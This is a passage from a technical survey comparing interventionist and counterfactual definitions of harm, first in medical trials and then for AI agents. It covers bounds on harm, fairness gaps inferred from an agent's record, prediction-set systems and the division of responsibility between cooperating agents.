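Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, propose a definition of harm that a trial can settle. Let $L$ stand for what doctors know about a patient before treatment, and let $w$ be utility. Treatment causes interventionist harm to a patient with $L = l$ if

$$E[w(Y(1)) \mid L=l] < E[w(Y(0)) \mid L=l].$$

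In the drug trial with recorded ages, the drug counts as harming old patients, whose recovery rate falls from 90% to 80%, but not young ones. Without the ages, it counts as harming nobody. The verdict thus depends on what the doctor knows, which is reasonable for judging a decision but odd for describing what happened to the patient.

Sarvet and Stensrud use medical ethics to defend the definition. Doctors who give either of two treatments that did equally well in trials have met the standard of due care, even though some patients would have fared better on the other one. So the injunction to "do no harm", as doctors apply it, can't simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm. They also question why some researchers give more weight to patients whom a treatment kills than to patients whom it would have saved, since either mistake leads to a death. If the weights are equal, the benefit minus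 the harm is the average effect, which a trial can estimate.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They criticize an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who combine a trial with records of what patients choose for themselves. In the trial, 49% of men recover with the treatment and 21% without it. In the records, 70% of men choose the treatment, and 49% of all men choose it and recover. Those recoveries account for the whole 49% in the trial, so men who would decline the treatment never recover on it. Likewise, 21% of all men decline it and recover, which accounts for every untreated recovery in the trial.

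| Men who, left to themselves, would | Share | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The treatment therefore saves 49% of men and harms 21%. A doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit, and doesn't know what a man would choose, will withhold the treatment, since 3 × 21 is more than 49. Then 21% of men recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. Their rule is to treat whenever the recovery rate is higher with treatment. This maximises recoveries, but that justifies the rule only to people who think nothing else matters.

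Mueller and Pearl told Sarvet and Stensrud that counterfactuals are "vital for effective decision-making policies", since the trial alone gives no sign that the treatment harms any men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that the records can also be used to identify who is at risk, so doctors only have to ask each man what he would choose. Among those who would decline, treatment lowers the recovery rate by 70 points, which is interventionist harm. If every man gets what he wants, 70% recover, more than if all men or none were treated.

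Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this generalises. With a trial alone, or with a trial and compatible records, researchers can prove that a treatment counterfactually harmed someone if and only if they can prove interventionist harm, either overall or among patients with a given intention. This is because the lower bound on the share of patients harmed is above zero only when treatment lowers the average outcome overall or in one of those groups.

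The theorem is about detecting harm, though, and agents can disagree even when they detect none. In the drug trial where recovery rose from 60% to 70%, neither approach proves harm, but an agent that plans for the largest possible harm with $\lambda = 1$ would still withhold the drug. The combined analysis also needs the trial and the records to cover the same kind of people. Dawid and Senn doubt that this ever holds. They cite a large arthritis trial in which patients on the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different results in the two halves, even though the protocols were nearly identical.

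### Three tuberculosis treatments

A more recent objection is that counting the people harmed can lead to inconsistent choices. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, invent three ways to handle latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes, with their ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1), 5/6 still have latent disease (4) | 3.5 |
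| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop disease resistant to weak antibiotics (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm only patients who would otherwise have kept latent disease and now have the extensively resistant kind. These are between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients, and the others benefit, so doctors switch to strong antibiotics. Weak antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients compared with strong ones, so doctors switch again, to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would.

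Knowing more about how each patient's outcomes under different treatments are paired wouldn't help. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better under every treatment. In that population, strong antibiotics work better than no treatment for two thirds of patients, weak antibiotics work better than strong ones for two thirds, and no treatment works better than weak antibiotics for two thirds.

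The cycle disappears when we weigh harm by its size, as Richens and colleagues' definition does. If we use the ranks as utilities, the average loss and the average gain in that population are both 2/3 of a rank in each of the three comparisons. An agent with no aversion to harm is therefore indifferent between the treatments, and an agent with any aversion to harm keeps whichever treatment is the default.

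This doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose an agent accepts a switch when the rise in expected utility is at least $\lambda$ times the expected harm. If it accepts a switch from A to B and another from B to C, it must also accept a switch from A to C. The rises in utility add up, and the harm of going straight to C is at most the total harm of the two steps, since nobody can lose more overall than she loses in the two steps combined. So the example is an objection to counting people, but not to Richens and colleagues' rule.

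Interventionist harm is free of cycles because it too puts outcomes on a numerical scale, but the ranking of treatments then depends on the scale. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the treatments reverses, although both scales rank the outcomes in the same way. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that a scale of this kind can be chosen to produce any order of the treatments.

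### The price of each approach

Interventionist harm gives the same score to the two treatments from the start of this report, since both have an 80% survival rate. Yet of every 100 patients, treatment 2 kills 10 who would have lived untreated and saves 10 more than treatment 1 does. Interventional fairness can also miss effects on individuals that cancel out on average, as in the earlier example of the college with the coin.

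A defender of the interventionist view can reply that a patient who doesn't know which group she belongs to has an 80% chance of surviving with either treatment, so she has no reason to prefer treatment 1. This argument is persuasive while she is choosing, but less so to the family of someone treatment 2 killed, who may feel that saving other patients doesn't justify the death.

Counterfactual harm addresses that complaint, but an agent that acts on it may forgo many recoveries to prevent fewer injuries, and those injuries may be ones that the data merely fail to rule out. If doctors can tell that a patient died of an allergic reaction and not of the disease, a compromise is possible. A trial can record the two kinds of death as different outcomes, and the utility function can count death from the reaction as worse. This needs no counterfactuals and would favour treatment 1, but it would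 overstate the harm of treatment 2, because half of the 20 patients it kills would have died of the disease anyway.

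## Harm and responsibility of AI agents: which responses carry over

People usually blame an agent more for harm it expected to cause. When the agent is an AI system, an observer may want to know both how fair or harmful its decisions are and how fair or harmful the system estimated them to be.

### What a record of decisions reveals

Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can work out from the agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to a world model, a structural causal model that describes its choices. They call any probability that this model implies a belief, without claiming anything about what goes on inside the program. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the outcomes of each decision in the setting where it learned. The observer sees the situations, decisions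 and outcomes, and sees every decision often enough to know its results.

Two world models can both be grounded and still make different predictions. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Both models predict the same blood pressure and the same recoveries under each treatment. Their predictions differ if a second drug sets every patient's blood pressure to the same level. Under one model, treatment 1 then works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. However many decisions the observer has watched, she can't tell which treatment the AI would choose for patients on the second drug.

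Watching the agent in more settings helps. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that respond almost optimally to every local change in their environment. The behaviour of such an agent determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, and the approximation improves as the agent gets closer to optimal. This model predicts the results of interventions, but it doesn't determine how a patient's outcome under one treatment relates to the same patient's outcome under another, and beliefs about counterfactual harm depend on that relationship.

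### Why harm is easier to infer than unfairness

Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $c$ the recorded context and $Y$ the utility, between 0 and 1. Bellot and colleagues define the fairness gap of a decision $d$, for people in group 0, as

$$\Upsilon = E[Y_{d,A=1} \mid A=0, c] - E[Y_d \mid A=0, c],$$

computed with the agent's own world model. It is how much better these people would do under the same decision had they belonged to group 1. If 60% of them do well, the gap can be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. In general it runs from minus the observed rate to one minus the observed rate, so the range is always exactly 1 wide and always contains 0.

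An observer can therefore never conclude that the agent believes a decision is unfair. She also can't conclude that the agent believes the decision is nearly fair, because a gap of at least a half, in one direction or the other, is always possible.

The harm gap compares the decision with a default. For outcomes that are either good or bad, it is the share of people who, according to the agent's model, would do well under the default and badly under the decision. Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the rates of good outcomes under the default and the decision. The limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds again:

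$$\max\{0,\ p_0-p_1\} \;\le\; \text{harm gap} \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\ 1-p_1\}.$$

The width of the range is the smallest of $p_0$, $1-p_0$, $p_1$ and $1-p_1$, so it is never more than a half. The range can also exclude 0. For example, if a decision lowers the rate of good outcomes from 70% to 60%, a grounded agent must believe that the decision harms at least 10% of people.

The two ranges differ because only one comes from something like an experiment. The agent varies its decisions and bases them only on the recorded context, so its record works like a trial of those decisions. Nobody varies the protected attribute, and unknown causes may link it to the outcome, so the record doesn't show how people in group 0 would have fared in group 1.

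An experiment on the attribute would reverse the order. Suppose that half of the people with context $c$ belong to group 1, that 70% of these do well, and that the attribute doesn't affect the context. If experimenters could put everyone in group 1 and 66% then did well, 62% of the people from group 0 must have done well, since the average of 62% and 70% is 66%. The fairness gap would be exactly 0.02. The right experiment can settle this gap because it is only a difference between averages, whereas the harm gap would remain a range even after every possible experiment on decisions.

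### A slip in the published formula

The limits printed in Theorem 6 of Bellot and colleagues' work are different:

$$\max\{0,\ p_0+p_1-1\} \;\le\; \text{harm gap} \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\ p_1\}.$$

These limits don't match the definition. If the same 90% of people do well under both decisions, nobody is harmed, so the harm gap is 0, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.8. The proof correctly reduces the harm gap to the probability of a good outcome under the default and a bad one under the decision, but then inserts the limits for a good outcome under both. The version Bellot and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2025 has the same terms.

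In the drug trial where recovery rises from 60% to 70%, the printed formula would put the harm between 0.3 and 0.6, but the true limits are 0 and 0.3. The printed range always has the same width as the correct one, so the error doesn't affect the comparison with fairness, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who used the formula as evidence that an agent knew it was causing harm.

The correct limits also depend on grounding. If the agent's beliefs about each rate can be off by 5 percentage points, then an agent whose decision lowers the rate from 70% to 60% may believe that both rates are 65% and that nobody is harmed. Bellot and colleagues discuss this approximate grounding and agents that have learned to pursue a proxy for the recorded utility. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, the record places no limit on what the agent would prefer in a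 new setting.

### Limiting harm before deployment

A designer can try to limit the harm a system does without caring what the system believes. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that help an expert classify something, such as a skin condition, by offering a short list of possible labels from which the expert must choose. This can make experts more accurate on average, but an expert who would have found the right label alone will fail if the list leaves it out.

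A threshold between 0 and 1 controls the length of the list. At 0 the list contains only the label that a classifier ranks highest, and at 1 it contains every label, so the expert effectively works alone. Straitouri and colleagues count a case as harm if the expert would succeed alone but fail with the list.

Richens and colleagues would start from an expert who used the list and failed, and ask whether she would have succeeded alone. Straitouri and colleagues start from the expert working alone and ask what would have happened with the list. They argue that their definition is more practical because harm can be estimated without deploying the system. The difference matters for a single case, but across all cases both definitions count the same ones as harmful. Their averages are therefore equal, and any assumption that makes one estimable before deployment does the same for the other.

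The two assumptions they consider both say that a shorter list makes the task easier, as long as it contains the right label:

- Counterfactual monotonicity applies this to each expert and each case. Anyone who would succeed with a longer list would also succeed with a shorter one that still contains the right label.
- Interventional monotonicity applies it to success rates. Among cases with the same features and the same right label, experts succeed at least as often with the shorter list.

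Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm occurs exactly when the expert is right without the list and the list omits the right label, so designers can count such cases from unaided predictions. Under interventional monotonicity, that count is only the lower limit. The upper limit also includes the cases where the expert is wrong without the list and the list contains the right label. This is because, when the right label is on the list, the share of experts whom the list harms can't exceed the share who fail with it, which can't exceed the share who fail without it.

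In an invented example, an expert working alone labels 77 of 100 images correctly. The list omits the right label for 3 of those 77 and includes it for 20 of the other 23. The harm is 3% under counterfactual monotonicity and between 3% and 23% under interventional monotonicity.

Researchers can test interventional monotonicity by randomly assigning lists of different lengths. They can't test counterfactual monotonicity, because nobody can label the same image for the first time twice. The lower limit on harm needs neither assumption, since an expert who must choose from a list without the right label is certain to fail. Researchers can prove harm here from records of the default alone, because the system's design fixes the other outcome.

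To keep the average harm below a limit, Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control. They take a sample of cases with known labels and unaided predictions, and choose the lowest threshold at which the number of harmful cases, plus one, is at most the limit multiplied by one more than the sample size. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most 9 harmful cases. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the expected harm for a new case is then at most 1%.

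They tested this on part of a dataset of 32,431 labels that 145 people gave to noisy photographs, each in one of 16 categories. They left out the noisiest photographs, which people labelled poorly. At the highest noise level they used, people working alone were right about 77% of the time, and the five classifiers between 69% and 85%. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm. The method's thresholds usually respected the limit but were often stricter than necessary. When the limit was 1%, the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded it. A second dataset, in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 labels with the help of lists, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

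These harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity, so the experiments can't show whether the lists also mislead people who would have chosen correctly. Under interventional monotonicity, Straitouri and colleagues found that the lower and upper limits on harm were often far apart. The figures also count all errors as equally harmful, which would be wrong for skin conditions.

### Dividing an outcome between agents

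An expert who must choose from a list shares responsibility for the result with whoever designed the list. When several agents act in turn, it is harder to tell what each contributed. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to a clinician who can override it. The AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly. The paper's model implies that she would have done better had the AI suggested treatment E. The AI may still not have made a mistake, because E may be no better than C and the clinician would have overridden it with a treatment that works.

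To separate these possibilities, they consider three worlds:

1. The AI suggests E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI suggests C, as it actually did.
3. The AI suggests C and takes its actual later actions, but the clinician acts as she would have in the first world.

The difference between the outcomes in the third and second worlds is the clinician-specific effect of suggesting E, the part of the effect that passes through the clinician's behaviour.

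An ordinary path-specific effect uses only two worlds, and it can miss how a treatment affects the patient through the clinician's later decisions. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A path-specific effect that blocks the treatment's direct influence on the patient also keeps the patient's condition as it was under treatment C. The clinician then has no reason to act differently, so the effect is 0, even though treatment E might have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions.

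Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated intensive-care unit, with up to 20 rounds of treatment and a simulated clinician. They searched failed treatments for single actions that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of such actions by the AI had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Someone who looked only at the total effect would often have blamed the AI for a difference that came through the clinician.

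### When every test agrees and the split doesn't

The example of the three companies in the section on path-specific fairness carries over directly to a case of shared responsibility. Let $X$ be a planning agent's choice between a cautious plan (0) and a risky one (1). Let $M$ be the server that an executing agent picks in response, and let $Y$ be 1 if the run causes damage. In each run, one of two servers is in use, with equal probability, and nobody logs which. The cautious plan never causes damage. The risky plan causes damage if the executing agent picks the server in use. After a risky plan, the executing agent picks at random, so half of these runs cause damage.

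The planner's direct share is the damage that the risky plan would cause if the executor picked the server it would have picked after a cautious plan. As with the companies, no test could show whether this share is 1, 0.5 or 0. It is 1 if the executor would have picked the server in use after a cautious plan, 0.5 if it would have picked at random, and 0 if it would have avoided that server. The executor's share is 0.5 minus the planner's. Even with perfect test data, investigators could therefore put all the blame on the planner or all of it on the executor.

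Hidden information causes the problem in this example, because the server in use influences both the executor's choice and the damage. Triantafyllou and colleagues rule out such hidden influences by assuming that the background factors are independent of each other, but the split is still not identifiable when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. They add that experiments wouldn't help. The problem is the same as in the kite graph. The patient's condition after the AI's suggestion appears in two worlds, once under C and once under E, and both values have to come from the same patient.

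### An assumption that makes the split unique

To fix the split, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity. This means each variable's values can be ordered so that raising the background factor never lowers the value when the direct causes are held fixed, whatever they are. In effect, everyone keeps the same rank when the treatment changes.

An invented example shows what this does. Patients' conditions on the next day are distributed as follows:

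| Condition the next day | On treatment C | On treatment E |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 50% | 20% |
| Same | 30% | 30% |
| Better | 20% | 50% |

In this model, each patient has a background number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the conditions are ordered worse, same, better. On C, patients below 0.5 get worse. On E, patients below 0.2 get worse and those between 0.2 and 0.5 stay the same. A patient who got worse on C has a number below 0.5, so on E she would have got worse with probability 0.4 and stayed the same with probability 0.6, with no chance of getting better.

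If the conditions are instead ordered worse, better, same, patients between 0.2 and 0.7 get better on E, so the patient who got worse on C would have got better on E with probability 0.6. Both orders reproduce the table exactly. Without any such assumption, her chance of getting better on E could be anything from 0 to 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any data and any choice of orders, some noise-monotonic model fits. The data therefore can't show that an order is wrong. A patient's condition has a natural order (worse, same, better), but eight possible treatments don't, and neither does a choice between moving up, down or straight ahead.

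They used a simulation, in which six agents move through a network and try to spread out evenly, to measure the errors caused by assuming a wrong order. They had written the equations themselves, so they knew the right answers. Assuming a wrong order could produce large errors, but assuming the exact reverse of the right one produced small errors. They call this interesting, but one should expect it, because reversing an order reverses every rank in both worlds, so the same outcomes still pair up. The remaining error is presumably due to sampling.

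For yes-or-no outcomes, assuming that people keep their ranks also makes the estimated share of people harmed as small as the data allow, as a correlation of 1 did in the drug trial.

### Ranges for long sequences of decisions

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) does not choose an order. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many causal models can fit the same process and give different counterfactual probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti derive formulas for the lowest and highest probability of each counterfactual step over all of these models, which avoids solving a huge optimisation problem. They then look for the policy that would have done best in the worst case.

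*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. Its method searches for a policy that would have guaranteed a chosen average result under every remaining possibility while changing as few of the agent's actions as possible. An investigator could use this to work out how many decisions would have had to be different to make a good result reliable. The method doesn't yet cover hidden common causes in the records or agents that see only part of their environment, as most agents on the open internet or in a hospital do.

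### What each response reports about an agent

Suppose that in a trial, 95% of the servers an agent patches work the next day, compared with 90% of the servers that engineers leave alone.

**Bounds.** The patch breaks at most 5% of the servers in the trial's patched group, because only 5% fail. This range is narrow because most servers work with or without the patch, and many routine tasks for agents are similar. Computing it requires a default and either a trial or a complete log of what the agent based its decisions on. But suppose a patched server fails and its owner wants to know whether the agent is to blame. The patch may have caused all of the failures or none of them, so the probability that it caused this one could be anywhere from 0 to 1, even though the limit on the policy's overall harm is tight.

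An agent could also apply bounds before it acts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates, for each action, an upper limit on the probability of violating a safety specification. It searches for a cautious hypothesis among those that are plausible given the data, and rejects the action if a violation is too likely under that hypothesis. This suits specifications about what will happen, such as "the server must not go down". If the specification forbids harm compared with a default, the data can't separate hypotheses that differ only in how outcomes under the action pair with outcomes under the default. How plausible each of these hypotheses is depends on the prior, as in the COMPAS study.

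**Sensitivity analysis** gives each server two hidden scores, as for the patients in the drug trial, and varies the correlation between them. If the scores are unrelated, 90% of the patched servers that fail would have worked without the patch. The agent is more likely than not to be blameless only if the correlation is above about 0.6. Engineers may be able to judge the correlation by checking whether the servers that fail after a patch were already unreliable. For the planner and the executor, the analysis varies how often the executor would have picked the server in use after a cautious plan, and the planner's direct share equals that frequency.

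The method works less well as the number of agents and steps grows, because each step adds assumptions to vary and nobody has a good sense of which combinations of values are realistic. It also works poorly for studying an agent's beliefs, because experts can estimate how strongly a server's two outcomes are related, but not how strongly the agent's world model relates them.

**Weaker criteria.** Under interventionist harm, the patch harms nobody unless engineers record some type of server that fails more often when patched. This criterion needs only the trial and is a sensible way to decide whether to keep using the agent, but it can't address the owner's complaint, which is about what would have happened to one server. For the planner, investigators could report the controlled direct effect, which is the damage the risky plan causes when they hold the executor's pick fixed. This measure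 leaves out how the executor would have responded.

A weaker criterion may do even worse for an agent's beliefs about fairness. Bellot and colleagues define a direct discrimination gap, which compares average utility when the attribute is set to 1 or to 0 and the context is held fixed. They argue that an agent's behaviour limits this gap, unlike the counterfactual fairness gap. But the width of their range is 2 minus the probability of the context. If 10% of people have the context in question, the range is 1.9 wide, out of a possible 2. The difficulty arises because the record contains no experiment on the attribute, not because the criterion is counterfactual. A criterion about interventions also needs such an experiment, or a causal graph that makes up for its absence.

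An auditor who can run the agent can still change the group listed in an applicant's file to test whether the agent uses that attribute directly, but this does not test the agent's beliefs about how people would fare.

**Added assumptions** give a single number for every incident. Under noise monotonicity, the patch never breaks a server that would have worked, so the agent is blameless for every failure. No trial could contradict that conclusion, and the agent's developer would have an obvious reason to adopt the assumption. Counterfactual monotonicity has the same weakness, although psychologists could at least study the mechanism by which a shorter list is supposed to help.

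Different parties may also bring different assumptions. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) studies how people or systems with competing causal models interpret the same information differently when judging fairness. It leaves to future work how to reconcile them, and whether AI agents with their own causal models would disagree in the same way. If they would, a planner and an executor could each have a causal model that fits every log and under which that agent is not to blame.

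A designer can guarantee counterfactual fairness by giving the agent only inputs that the protected attribute doesn't affect. This is possible for a scoring program with six fields, but an agent that reads emails and personal statements takes in text that a person's sex or race has almost certainly influenced, and no one can list the unaffected parts.

For harm, the corresponding guarantee comes from taking the default action, and it also covers harm that passes through other agents. For a system that offers lists of labels, the default action is a list that contains every label, which is safe but useless. The guarantee is also useless for agents whose job is to intervene. If the default for a monitoring agent is to stay silent, an agent that never raises an alarm harms nobody by this measure, whatever happens to the people relying on it. Designers would have to set the default to what a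 competent monitor does, and only a monitor that is already competent can guarantee that it meets that default.

### Replaying the log

When software makes the decision, investigators can sometimes avoid all of these methods. If the log contains the inputs, the random numbers and a snapshot of the environment, they can rerun the episode with one action changed. They could also record the executor's reply to a cautious plan and apply it to the risky one, which shows the planner's direct share. The result is a fact about the program, but a slightly arbitrary one, because many programs choose an action by drawing a random number and going down a list of options. Sorting the list differently could change what the agent would have done in that episode without changing any of its probabilities. A clinician's response can't be rerun this way because it has no stored random numbers. Investigators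 can replace her with a simulated clinician, as Triantafyllou and colleagues did, but the answer then depends on the equations they wrote for the simulation.
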